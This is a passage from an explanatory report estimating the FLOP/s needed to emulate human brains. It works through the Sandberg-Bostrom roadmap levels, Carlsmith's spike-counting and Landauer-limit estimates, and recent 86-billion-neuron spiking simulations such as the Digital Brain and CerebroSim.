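For levels 6 to 10, the printed results match the product of their factors, but the factors are much less certain. The roadmap uses 1,000 operations per update for a chemical concentration, the state of a protein complex and a single molecule alike, although the calculations would be very different. This figure is probably best treated as a placeholder.

Level 7 tracks 1,000 proteins and metabolites in each of 10^16 compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that at most about 35,000 types of protein take part directly in signalling between and within neurons. Including all of these would raise the figure for a brain from 10^26 to 3.5×10^27 FLOP/s. But they also report that around 200 chemicals are known to be involved in changing synaptic strength, and that much of this network may consist of parallel versions of a few basic functions. If so, a model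 with fewer chemicals might behave the same way.

The update rate at level 7 could be far too high for most of the substances. Gene expression changes over minutes to hours, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that a program that doesn't track individual proteins can update it less often than a neuron's voltage. The table still assumes 10,000 updates a second for everything. If 900 of the 1,000 substances changed slowly enough for one update a second, they would add less than a thousandth to the computation needed for the other 100, and the total would fall to 10^25 FLOP/s, the same as level 6. The extra biology at level 7 takes so much computing power mainly because the formula updates fast and slow processes at the same rate.

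### Scale separation

Emulation would not require 10^43 FLOP/s if a coarser model behaved in the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom call the condition that makes this possible scale separation. When two sets of processes differ enough in size or speed, the larger or slower ones can become insensitive to the details of the smaller or faster ones. A physicist can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without simulating each atom. A program that emulates an old computer tracks the computer's bits and ignores the electric currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, because their large-scale motion cannot be predicted without also simulating the small-scale motion.

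Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where the brain might have such a gap. One is the synapse, where a simple rule for the strength of a signal might replace the chemistry that produces it. Another is between single molecules and their concentrations, which would make level 10 unnecessary even if the chemistry mattered. They consider a gap above the level of neurons, where only the activity of small columns of cells would count, less likely. They conclude that emulating the brain is infeasible if it has no suitable gap, because any model would leave out smaller-scale influences that affect the result.

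Some evidence suggests that the coarsest models leave out too much. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating a single neuron could influence a decision based on the senses. A model that tracks only the average activity of thousands of neurons could easily miss such an effect. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether a model also needs to include the molecules inside that neuron.

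The brain's noise is a reason to expect that an emulation can omit some detail. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing until two copies no longer match, so no emulation could follow the original spike for spike for long. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that it behave within the range expected of the original under the same noise. They suggest that errors smaller than the noise might be acceptable, since the result would in practice be indistinguishable from something the original brain could have done. This standard is plausible, but applying it requires knowing which small errors average out and which grow into a different memory or decision.

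Finding out how much biological detail an emulation needs will take experiments. One could build a very detailed model of a small nervous system, simplify it step by step and see when its behaviour changes noticeably. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting detailed data on worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies for much the same purpose, and they still list the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question.

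Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, concluded that a model finer than the level where the scales separate gains no fidelity, while a coarser one lacks functions that matter. If that is right, the roadmap's eight figures estimate different quantities, and averaging them would make no sense. The figure to multiply by 8.3 billion is the one for the coarsest level that works, if any of them does. The first emulations might need more computing power than this, because researchers would not yet know what they could safely leave out.

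### The workshop poll

Sandberg and Bostrom informally asked the workshop's participants which level an emulation would require. The consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two others thought some elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first, although most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 and 5.

With the printed figures, the consensus ranges from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s for a brain and from 8.3×10^27 to 8.3×10^34 for humanity, a span of seven orders of magnitude even though the participants broadly agreed. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 as the estimates for the levels the participants found most plausible, but omits the factors behind them. The first two are less firm than they look in that list because of the problems with the arithmetic at levels 4 and 5. If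 the level 4 estimate used event-driven synapses, the consensus would span about nine orders of magnitude.

The participants also had different goals in mind. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, but that an emulation would probably need level 6 or finer to capture all the effects of ion channels, chemical messengers and synaptic randomness on the brain's computing. Others thought that even individual properties would require at least level 5. The lower end of the consensus is therefore probably too optimistic for emulating particular people, as opposed to a generic human brain.

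A mixed model like the one the two more cautious participants described could need much more computing power than one might expect. If just a millionth of the brain had to run at level 9, that part alone would take 10^24 FLOP/s, or 100 times the printed figure for the whole brain at level 5. The total would depend almost entirely on how small the detailed part could be.

An informal poll of workshop guests is weak evidence about biology. Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects, and people who attend a meeting on brain emulation may well be more inclined than other neuroscientists to think it feasible at a manageable level of detail. The poll still influenced Sandberg's 2014 model. He drew the required level of detail at random, centring the distribution on detailed electrophysiology because of the workshop consensus, with a spread of one level. A fifth of his 100,000 simulated futures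 never had enough computing power for an emulation. That result partly reflects the poll, so it can't be used as an independent check on it.

Sandberg also concluded that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS (million instructions per second), which he equated roughly with level 7. But the roadmap's figure for level 7 is 10^26 operations per second, or 10^20 MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction. He probably meant 10^27 operations per second.

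At the 2023 workshop, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet raised an omission that particularly affects levels 4 and 5, where the roadmap's counts cover only neurons and their connections. He argued that glial cells, which he said make up 80 percent of the cells in the cortex, also contribute to the brain's computing. According to Foresight Institute's summary, he concluded that computational models of what these cells do are lacking. Nobody can therefore yet say how many operations a glial cell would need. If each needed as many operations as a neuron with all its synapses, and the 80 percent held for the whole brain, the total would rise fivefold, which is less than the difference between two readings of the roadmap's units.

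## Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 and the ceiling set by the brain's power supply

The roadmap does not settle which level of detail an emulation needs. In 2020, Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to do anything a human brain can do, by whatever method. After consulting more than 30 experts, he considered 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, with 10^15 as his best guess. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent.

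For 8.3 billion people, the range is 8.3×10^22 to 8.3×10^26 FLOP/s, and the best guess is 8.3×10^24. The 10^21 threshold becomes 8.3×10^30 FLOP/s.

### Counting spikes at synapses

In his main calculation, which he calls the mechanistic method, Carlsmith considers only the signals between cells. Whatever happens inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends out. A program that reproduced every cell's signals could therefore leave out most of the chemistry that produces them. For the synapses, he multiplies three numbers:

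FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike at a synapse.

He then makes separate allowances for the neurons' "decisions" to fire and for learning.

| Part of the calculation | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for synapses | 10^13 | 10^17 |
| FLOP/s for firing decisions | 10^13 | 10^17 |
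| FLOP/s for learning | under 10^13 | 10^17 |
| FLOP/s, one brain | 10^13 | 10^17 |
| FLOP/s, humanity | 8.3×10^22 | 8.3×10^26 |

Strictly, the three parts add up to about three times the totals shown. Carlsmith ignores the difference because the inputs are so rough.

Carlsmith uses lower firing rates than many earlier estimates because he gives most weight to the brain's energy supply. In 2003, Lennie calculated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, or 0.94 on assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings from human brains give higher averages, typically 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, but electrodes may be more likely to detect the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so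 rarely that recordings could miss them. If the higher rates are right, the synapse figures rise by a factor of four or five.

The low value of one operation per spike assumes that when a spike arrives, the program only adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high value of 100 allows for more realistic synapses, whose effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 operations for this in 2010, and Carlsmith leaves the other 60 as a margin.

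Both values assume that synapses need computation only when a spike arrives, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the results depend heavily on this. If every synapse instead needed one operation per millisecond, the synapses alone would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, or 8.3×10^26 to 8.3×10^27 FLOP/s for humanity.

### Firing, learning and everything else

Synapses far outnumber neurons, but calculating when neurons fire can take as much computation as simulating the synapses, because a program typically updates each neuron at every time step and each synapse only when a spike arrives.

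Carlsmith's low value for firing decisions treats neurons as the simple units of artificial neural networks, updated 100 times a second. For 10^11 neurons, that takes 10^13 FLOP/s. Izhikevich's spiking model takes about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model about 10^17. Carlsmith considers Hodgkin-Huxley neurons more detailed than necessary, and expects many computational neuroscientists to agree.

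Learning is one of the largest uncertainties because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain does it. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it might take three to five operations per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation of a network that doesn't learn. A model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables, so that new memories are less likely to overwrite old ones. This might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Carlsmith's allowance of up to 100 operations per spike covers all of these only if spikes are the right thing to count.

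The growth of new connections adds little to the computing power needed, because it is slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where many synapses form, appear or disappear over two weeks. Even if each change required a very long calculation, the total would barely rise.

Carlsmith adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as those carried by hormone-like molecules or glial cells. He accepts that some of them matter for behaviour, but argues that they are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes, so a program could update them with little computation.

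The glial cell counts he cites support him. The cortex has about three glial cells per neuron, but the brain as a whole has about one. If a glial cell took as much computation as a neuron, the total would at most roughly double, whereas it would rise fivefold if Jolivet's 80 percent applied everywhere. Glial cells also use far less energy than neurons, about 3 percent as much per cell by one estimate.

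The case for leaving out electrical synapses, which let current pass directly from one neuron to another without waiting for a spike, is weaker. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith told Carlsmith that a program could update them at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, each would need about a thousand times as many updates as an ordinary synapse that receives one spike a second. They would therefore add little to the total only if they were much more than a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because experts seem to regard their role as minor, but that isn't a measurement of the computing power they would need.

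### Where 10^15 comes from

Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is the middle of his range on a logarithmic scale. Mid-range inputs give a similar result: 3×10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes a second and 10 operations per spike come to 9×10^14 FLOP/s. Izhikevich's neuron model, which Carlsmith considers a decent default, gives 1.3×10^15 FLOP/s for the firing decisions of 10^11 neurons. But the final choice is a judgement, not the output of a single calculation. In the shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), he explains that he found the arguments for figures below his range more compelling than those for figures above it.

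Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. It is also his median estimate for running one particular kind of brain-like model. Neither figure is an estimate of the minimum computation required. He compares his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

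He also checked the range against computer vision. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, uses 10^9 operations per image. People can recognise around ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. If truly human-level recognition would take 100 times as much and occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity, scaling up by neuron count gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

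Carlsmith describes both adjustments as "very made-up", so he takes the agreement only as weak evidence that his range isn't far too low. Estimates based on deep-network models of the retina are higher, from 10^16 to 10^20, but he gives them even less weight.

### Experts on both sides

Several of the experts thought the brain might need much more. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that learning may adjust ion channels as well as synapses, and neurons have many more channels than synapses. Eric Jonas thought that computation in dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, could conceivably raise the computing power a simple model needs by one to five orders of magnitude. Applied to 10^15, that increase would give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for a brain and 8.3×10^25 to 8.3×10^29 for humanity.

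Stephen Larson works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate a worm with 302 neurons. He doubted that very simplified neurons would be adequate, and warned that the successes of simple models may come from the easier cases. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the worm's neurons since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations.

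Carlsmith's main answer on dendrites came from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith did the work. A dendrite's branches merge on the way to the cell body, which limits how many separate calculations it can perform. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a threshold function that takes 10 operations, the total is 1,010 operations. If the inputs first pass through ten branches, each with its own threshold function, the total is 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, it rises only about elevenfold.

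But this comparison counts operations for every input at every time step, while the main calculation counts them only when a spike arrives. As Carlsmith points out, if the branches had to be updated at every step, 100 or 1,000 of them per neuron could easily raise the total by a factor of 100 or 1,000. The argument therefore supports his estimate only if a few branches per neuron are enough, or if a program can update them less often. He also mentions a deep-network model of a single neuron that would put the whole brain at about 10^21, but he is reluctant to rely on one result.

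His more general answer is that ignorance about the brain isn't evidence for a high figure, even if it keeps us from ruling one out. That is sound reasoning if the goal is a best guess. Larson preferred to plan for the worst case, which makes more sense for someone who has to build a machine that will certainly be big enough.

Other experts thought simple models would be enough, or that even these might include unnecessary detail. Anthony Zador believed that integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, were adequate. Markus Meister pointed out that very large groups of neurons carry the same piece of information, presumably because a single neuron is too unreliable. Wärnberg and Kumar suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Computer hardware is far more reliable than neurons, so a program might track these variables without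 simulating each cell. Carlsmith thought this could greatly reduce the computing power required, and put the idea at the top of his list for further work.

He was less impressed by the argument that some people manage without a cerebellum. Some have only mild impairments, but others have severe ones, and certain skills presumably depend on the cerebellum. Even leaving it out, with its 80 percent of the brain's neurons, would lower the figure by less than one order of magnitude.

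### Matching people's abilities and emulating people

Carlsmith defines a task purely by its inputs and outputs. He explicitly leaves out consciousness and continuity with a particular person, and he has a generic brain in mind. If he is right, 8.3×10^24 FLOP/s is enough to match the abilities of 8.3 billion people, but emulating the 8.3 billion people alive now might take more.

There is a reasonable case for using the figure anyway. Unlike Moravec's estimate from the retina, the mechanistic method includes an allowance for every neuron and synapse. Two people presumably differ mainly in which of their neurons connect and how strongly. A program stores those differences as data, so replacing one person's connections with another's doesn't change the number of additions per second. If no other differences matter, emulating a particular person requires an accurate scan but no more FLOP/s than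 emulating a generic one. Slow chemical signals that affect someone's mood might also take little computation to include, for the same reason that Carlsmith leaves them out of his total.

The argument against is that a model can perform the tasks well enough and still fail to reproduce the person. Suppose a simplified learning rule lets the program learn a language as quickly as the original brain would, but makes it retain and forget different experiences. The program would pass any test of ability, but after a year it might remember different conversations and have different habits. Replacing a group of neurons with a few variables could similarly preserve a skill but lose some of the person's own associations.

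Most of the reasons for thinking 10^15 too high are weaker when the goal is to emulate a particular person. Redundancy among neurons reduces the computation needed only if the redundant detail makes no difference to that person, and a more efficient method doesn't help if it doesn't follow the brain's own steps. The reasons for thinking 10^15 too low are at least as strong for emulation, so 8.3×10^24 FLOP/s is better treated as near the bottom of the plausible range. The upper value of 8.3×10^26 allows for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and up to 100 operations per spike for learning, but it may still not cover detailed dendrites.

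In an appendix, Carlsmith considers whether one could estimate the FLOP/s for a program that works the way the brain does, but finds no definition of this similarity that singles out one number. For example, a program might divide its work between two halves, as the brain's hemispheres do, but use completely different methods within each half. It is unclear whether that program would be similar enough to count.

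In the proposal closest to emulation, Nick Beckstead suggests that every state of the program should correspond to a state of the brain, and that the steps from one state to the next should correspond as well. Carlsmith thinks something like this might work. Someone would still have to decide how accurate the match must be and which operations count as a single step, and those decisions would largely determine how much computing power is needed.

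### The Landauer limit

The mechanistic method depends on knowing which parts of the brain matter. In his limit method, Carlsmith instead starts from the brain's power supply and asks how much information processing it could support, whatever the mechanism.

The physical basis is Landauer's principle, which says that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. When a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, nobody can recover the original two numbers from the result. The computer has erased information, and its memory now has fewer possible states. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total disorder, or entropy, to fall, so the computer must release at least a certain amount of heat into its surroundings. For each bit erased, the minimum is

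E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvin, or 37 °C, this gives

1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3×10^-21 joules per bit.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3×10^-21 joules (Landauer's limit), so a brain can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second. For 8.3 billion brains, the limit is about 5.8×10^31 bits per second.

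The inputs are fairly well established by the standards of this subject. Most estimates of the brain's power consumption are between 10 and 20 watts, perhaps 40 percent of which goes to upkeep rather than signalling. Taking 10 watts and subtracting that share lowers the limit to about 2×10^21. Cold air around the head does not change the limit, because the brain has to release its heat through the blood and skull, which are at about body temperature.

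Carlsmith notes that Sandberg's 2016 figure is somewhat higher, at 1.6×10^22 operations per second. Sandberg used 1.3×10^-21 joules per bit, which the formula gives if one takes the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm. This probably explains the difference.

### From erased bits to FLOP/s

Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase, but it doesn't directly limit the FLOP/s a computer would need to match the brain. To derive that limit, Carlsmith must also assume that each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, on average, and that one floating-point operation is enough to reproduce what the step achieves. On these assumptions, 7×10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain.

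The ceiling is lower if we assume each step uses more energy. The table gives four versions of the ceiling, using Carlsmith's rounding. The molecule ATP supplies most of the energy in cells, and one molecule releases about 35 times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit.

| Least cost of a step worth one FLOP | Ceiling, one brain (FLOP/s) | Ceiling, humanity (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One bit erased | 7×10^21 | 5.8×10^31 |
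| Eight bits erased, as when two 8-bit numbers become one | 10^21 | 8.3×10^30 |
| One molecule of ATP | 10^20 | 8.3×10^29 |
| 512 bits erased, as in an efficient digital circuit for multiplying 8-bit numbers | 10^19 | 8.3×10^28 |

The 10^21 in Carlsmith's probability estimate matches the second row. The last row is the least convincing ceiling because it assumes the brain is as wasteful as a digital multiplier. Analogue circuits can multiply with far fewer components, and the brain may well do something similar.

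The main objection is that a computation doesn't have to erase anything. A computer that multiplies two numbers and keeps one of them along with the answer can recover the other. In principle, any calculation can be arranged like this, with only a moderate increase in time and memory.

Finding the two prime factors of a large number is an extreme case. Each such number has exactly one pair of prime factors, so the answer preserves all the information in the question, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for computing it. Yet factoring one 240-digit number took about 900 years of processor time. If the brain computed in a similarly reversible way, it could do far more than one FLOP's worth of work for each bit it erased.

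The experts disagreed about how seriously to take this ceiling. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought that some nearly reversible processes might play a part in the brain's computing, though he saw no sign in biology of what engineers in his field are trying to build. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, noted that if reversible mechanisms were available to evolution, brains might have relied on them from the start. David Wolpert said that a rigorous calculation would be a large research project, but he expected the simple version to overestimate the brain's computing substantially.

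Jess Riedel and Jared Kaplan both thought the assumption was probably right. Riedel argued that perception consists largely of throwing information away. Trillions of photons reach the eye, but the person may only need to know whether to dodge a rock to the left or right. Kaplan expected most computing systems to erase roughly one bit per operation, because they usually can't do much with a single bit before erasing it.

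Measurements of the brain's energy use provide stronger support. A typical spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the Landauer minimum, and Wolpert noted that it conveys a single bit. Nearly reversible computing would need exceptionally precise hardware that loses almost no energy, whereas the brain is warm and noisy and relies on the diffusion of chemicals, which is irreversible. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it uses about seven million times the Landauer minimum for each operation. The V100 chip uses about a billion times the minimum.

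Carlsmith concedes that these arguments hardly depend on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. They are based on how much energy the brain's mechanisms use. The ceiling is therefore a well-supported judgement about biology, and a brain that exceeded it would not necessarily violate any law of physics.

Firmer physical limits exist, but they are far too high to be useful. In 2000, Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5×10^50 operations per second, and that its memory would then resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

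### Why molecular models can exceed the ceiling

The roadmap's printed estimates first exceed the ceiling of 7×10^21 FLOP/s at level 5, where the estimate is 10^22. At level 10, which tracks individual molecules, the estimate is 10^43, more than 10^21 times the ceiling. This looks like a contradiction, since a real brain contains all those molecules and runs on 20 watts.

The ceiling applies to the information processing that the brain performs, whereas 10^43 FLOP/s is the arithmetic a computer would need to simulate the motion of the brain's molecules. A 300-millilitre glass of water contains about 10^25 molecules, the same number that the roadmap assumes for the brain. By the roadmap's formula, simulating the water would also take 10^43 FLOP/s, although the water performs no useful computation and needs no power supply. The molecules move without erasing any record of where they were, so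 Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for each step of their motion, but a digital computer simulating them has to calculate every step.

The same thing happens when one computer simulates another in too much detail. A V100 has about 2×10^10 transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Allowing one operation per transistor per cycle, Carlsmith estimates that simulating the chip would take 2×10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the 10^14 FLOP/s the chip can deliver. He also describes a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502, an old microprocessor that ran at about a million cycles per second. On a computer running at about a billion cycles per second, the simulated chip ran at only about a thousand cycles per second, so each simulated cycle took about a million cycles of the newer machine.

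A system can take a lot of computing power to simulate without being a powerful computer itself. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do the other computing tasks a supercomputer can.

The ceiling does not limit how much computing power a molecular-level model of the brain would need. But if Carlsmith's assumption holds, some program running at no more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s could do everything a brain does, and most of the detail in a 10^43 FLOP/s model would be unnecessary for that purpose.

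The same may be true of a model of one particular person, since that person's memories and character affect behaviour through the same signals, powered by the same 20 watts. But the energy budget doesn't show what such a program would look like. Researchers who couldn't find one might have to run a more detailed model, with whatever computing power it requires.

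## Spiking models with as many neurons as a human brain

Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s depends mainly on counting the spikes that reach synapses. Two Chinese groups have now run spiking models with 86 billion neurons, so such estimates can be compared with the capacity of the machines used. The better documented model, the Digital Brain, would need a machine with a capacity of about 8×10^18 FLOP/s to run in real time, or 7×10^28 FLOP/s for all of humanity. Its arithmetic would probably use less than a thousandth of that capacity, because the chips spend most of their time fetching data and waiting for one another.

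### The Digital Brain

The Digital Brain, the Fudan University simulation that Schons describes, is based on scans of one of its developers, Jianfeng Feng. As Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) explain in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, the model divides his brain into about 24,000 small blocks. The developers used one type of MRI scan to set the number of neurons in each block. They used another, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, to set the probability that neurons in one block connect to neurons in another.

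Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. When a spike arrives at a synapse, its effect on the neuron jumps up and then fades exponentially. All synapses of the same type on a neuron fade at the same rate, so the program can keep a single running total, J, for each type:

dJ/dt = −J/τ + the weights of the spikes that have just arrived,

where τ sets how quickly the effect fades. With four types of synapse, the program updates four totals per neuron every millisecond, instead of a separate value for each of several hundred synapses. A synapse needs arithmetic only when a spike reaches it, and then little more than adding its weight to a total.

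Lu and colleagues report 47.8 trillion synapses. But they also report an average of 100 inputs per neuron in the cerebellum and 1,000 elsewhere, which makes 23.9 trillion, half as many. Perhaps they count each connection twice because it acts through two types of receptor. Even the higher number is less than half the low end of the usual range for a human brain, 10^14 to 10^15.

The model in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) ran on 14,012 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many similar calculations in parallel. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30. The slowdown factor of 120 that Schons mentions is for the highest rate.

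The GPUs had a combined peak performance of 1.26×10^17 FLOP/s, or about 9×10^12 each. If 65 times as many GPUs would run the model 65 times as fast, real time at 7 spikes a second requires

14,012 × 65 ≈ 910,000 GPUs, with a peak of 8.2×10^18 FLOP/s.

At that rate, emulating 8.3 billion people would take 7.6×10^15 GPUs. The table also includes a version with ten times as many synapses, which Lu and colleagues estimate would need about nine times as much hardware.

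| Version of the Digital Brain | Peak FLOP/s, one brain | Peak FLOP/s, humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 7 spikes a second | 8.2×10^18 | 6.8×10^28 |
| 30 spikes a second | 1.5×10^19 | 1.2×10^29 |
| 7 spikes a second, ten times the synapses | 7.4×10^19 | 6.1×10^29 |

Seven spikes a second is a high average for a human brain; Carlsmith assumed 0.1 to 1. But a lower rate would not make this program much faster. Raising the rate from 7 to 30 less than doubled the running time, and extending the trend downwards suggests that simulating a second of brain time would take about 50 seconds even if no neuron fired.

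The assumption of perfect scaling is optimistic. At the end of every simulated millisecond, all the GPUs wait for the slowest one to finish. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests at normal firing rates, the slowest took 1.6 times as long as the average. Spreading the same neurons over more GPUs also means sending each spike to more GPUs. To run the model in real time, 910,000 GPUs would have to finish their calculations and exchange their spikes within each millisecond. They probably couldn't do that with this software, although better software might need fewer GPUs.

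### Other large runs

Lu and colleagues list two simulations that approached the human number of neurons before the Digital Brain did. In 2012, IBM researchers simulated 65 billion neurons of the kind used in the company's brain-inspired TrueNorth chip. In 2020, a Japanese group simulated a human-scale cerebellum on all 82,944 nodes, or linked computers, of the K supercomputer.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown factor |
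|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Compass (2012) | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 388 |
| Cerebellum on the K computer (2020) | 68 billion | not listed | 416 |
| Digital Brain, 7 spikes a second | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not stated |

Smaller models have already run in real time. A cat-scale model of the cerebellum, with a billion neurons, took 0.78 seconds to simulate each second of brain time on a machine with 1,280 processors. The cerebellum is unusually easy to simulate quickly because its structure is regular and repeating. Lu and colleagues similarly found that an artificial brain in which each block connected only to two neighbours ran much faster than a network of the same size with realistic long-range wiring.

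JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, may run a model with as many neurons as the human cortex. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that a team led by the neurophysicist Markus Diesmann was preparing the run and had already demonstrated a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the machine. The technical paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, including Diesmann, 2025), presents that size only as a projection. The largest actual network it reports had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of an Italian supercomputer.

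To study larger networks, Golosio and colleagues had four GPUs build their share of the network without running it. This tests whether the network would fit in memory and how long it would take to set up, but not how fast it would run. The projected 100 trillion connections would be fewer than the 164 trillion synapses in the most precise estimate for the human neocortex.

The same paper provides a check on the Digital Brain's speed. Golosio and colleagues simulated 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, on 32 V100 GPUs. The model ran about 15 times slower than real time. With perfect scaling, running it in real time would take 480 GPUs, each handling about 50 million synapses. The equivalent figure for the Digital Brain is 52 million. The two projects used different chips and software, so the close agreement is partly luck, but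 it suggests that the Digital Brain was not unusually slow.

At 50 million synapses per GPU, a brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses needs 2 million to 20 million GPUs. If each GPU has the same peak performance as those in the Digital Brain, the total is 1.8×10^19 to 1.8×10^20 FLOP/s per brain and 1.5×10^29 to 1.5×10^30 FLOP/s for humanity.

### Memory and messages

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run so far, which simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each node has a peak performance of 1.206×10^14 FLOP/s, for a combined theoretical peak of 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s. The program sustained 2.444×10^16 FLOP/s, or 1.1 percent of that combined peak.

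Feng and colleagues report that the main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds, but not how much brain time it simulated. Without that figure, nobody can calculate the slowdown factor or how many such machines would be needed for real time. Multiplying the sustained rate by 8.3 billion people gives 2.0×10^26 FLOP/s, but this would be the total for humanity only if the simulation had run in real time.

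The 1.1 percent results mostly from how little arithmetic a spike requires. To deliver one, a processor must look up which neurons it goes to, how strong each connection is and how long the signal takes to arrive. It then adds a number to a running total. A LineShine node can read about 8×10^12 bytes a second from its fastest memory, and it can perform 15 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If the record of one synapse takes up 8 bytes, the node could perform 120 operations while reading it, so a node that needs to perform only one uses less than 1 percent of its arithmetic capacity.

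The real program is more complicated. Updating a neuron takes more arithmetic per byte, but delivering spikes often makes the processor wait even longer for data, because the targets are scattered across memory. Feng and colleagues moved the most heavily used data into the fastest memory and had the program request the next synapse before it was needed. Both measures helped, but memory still mainly limited spike delivery.

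Communication between nodes is the other constraint. The average message in CerebroSim contains only 357 bytes, whereas a network link works efficiently with messages of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. CerebroSim therefore bundles messages going the same way. Spikes also take time to travel through a brain, 76 time steps on average in the model, so the program can send many of them early, while the processors are busy with something else. These changes made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version with standard communication routines.

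Even so, the network connecting the nodes accounts for little of the gap between peak and sustained performance in this run. The program used only about 1.2 percent of peak even when it simulated a much smaller piece of brain on 144 nodes, so most of the loss occurs inside the nodes.

The network would matter more in a real-time run, because each node would have less to calculate between messages. Feng and colleagues saw this effect when they simulated half a brain. Efficiency fell from 93 percent on 9,216 nodes to 71 percent on 18,432, because each node no longer had enough computation to fill the time spent on communication.

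The Digital Brain used an even smaller share of its hardware's peak arithmetic speed. Lu and colleagues measured how fast the GPUs ran each part of the calculation. The fastest part, updating the synaptic currents, ran at 150 billion FLOP/s, less than 2 percent of one GPU's peak. Adding up incoming spikes ran at 2 to 5 billion FLOP/s, at most about 0.05 percent of the peak.

The model needs roughly 7×10^14 to 7×10^15 FLOP/s. Its integrate-and-fire neurons take 3.4×10^14 to 3.4×10^15 of that, and its synapses take the rest. Each of the 47.8 trillion synapses receives 7 spikes a second, for a total of 3.3×10^14, and each spike is assumed to take one to ten operations. Running one such model for every living person would take 5.6×10^24 to 5.6×10^25 FLOP/s.

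This is close to Carlsmith's 10^15, but the hardware for a real-time Digital Brain would have a peak 1,200 to 12,000 times higher. Both numbers are reasonable measures of the computing power the model takes. The lower one is the amount of arithmetic in the model, and the higher one is the peak of the machine needed to run it, at least with GPUs and software like these.

The gap may well grow. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the peak performance of chips has tripled every two years, while the speed at which they read memory has risen 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between them 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates multiply peak performance by about 240, memory speed by about 10 and link speed by about 5. A forecast based only on FLOP/s would therefore give too early a date for real-time brain models.

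### Fixed synapses and random wiring

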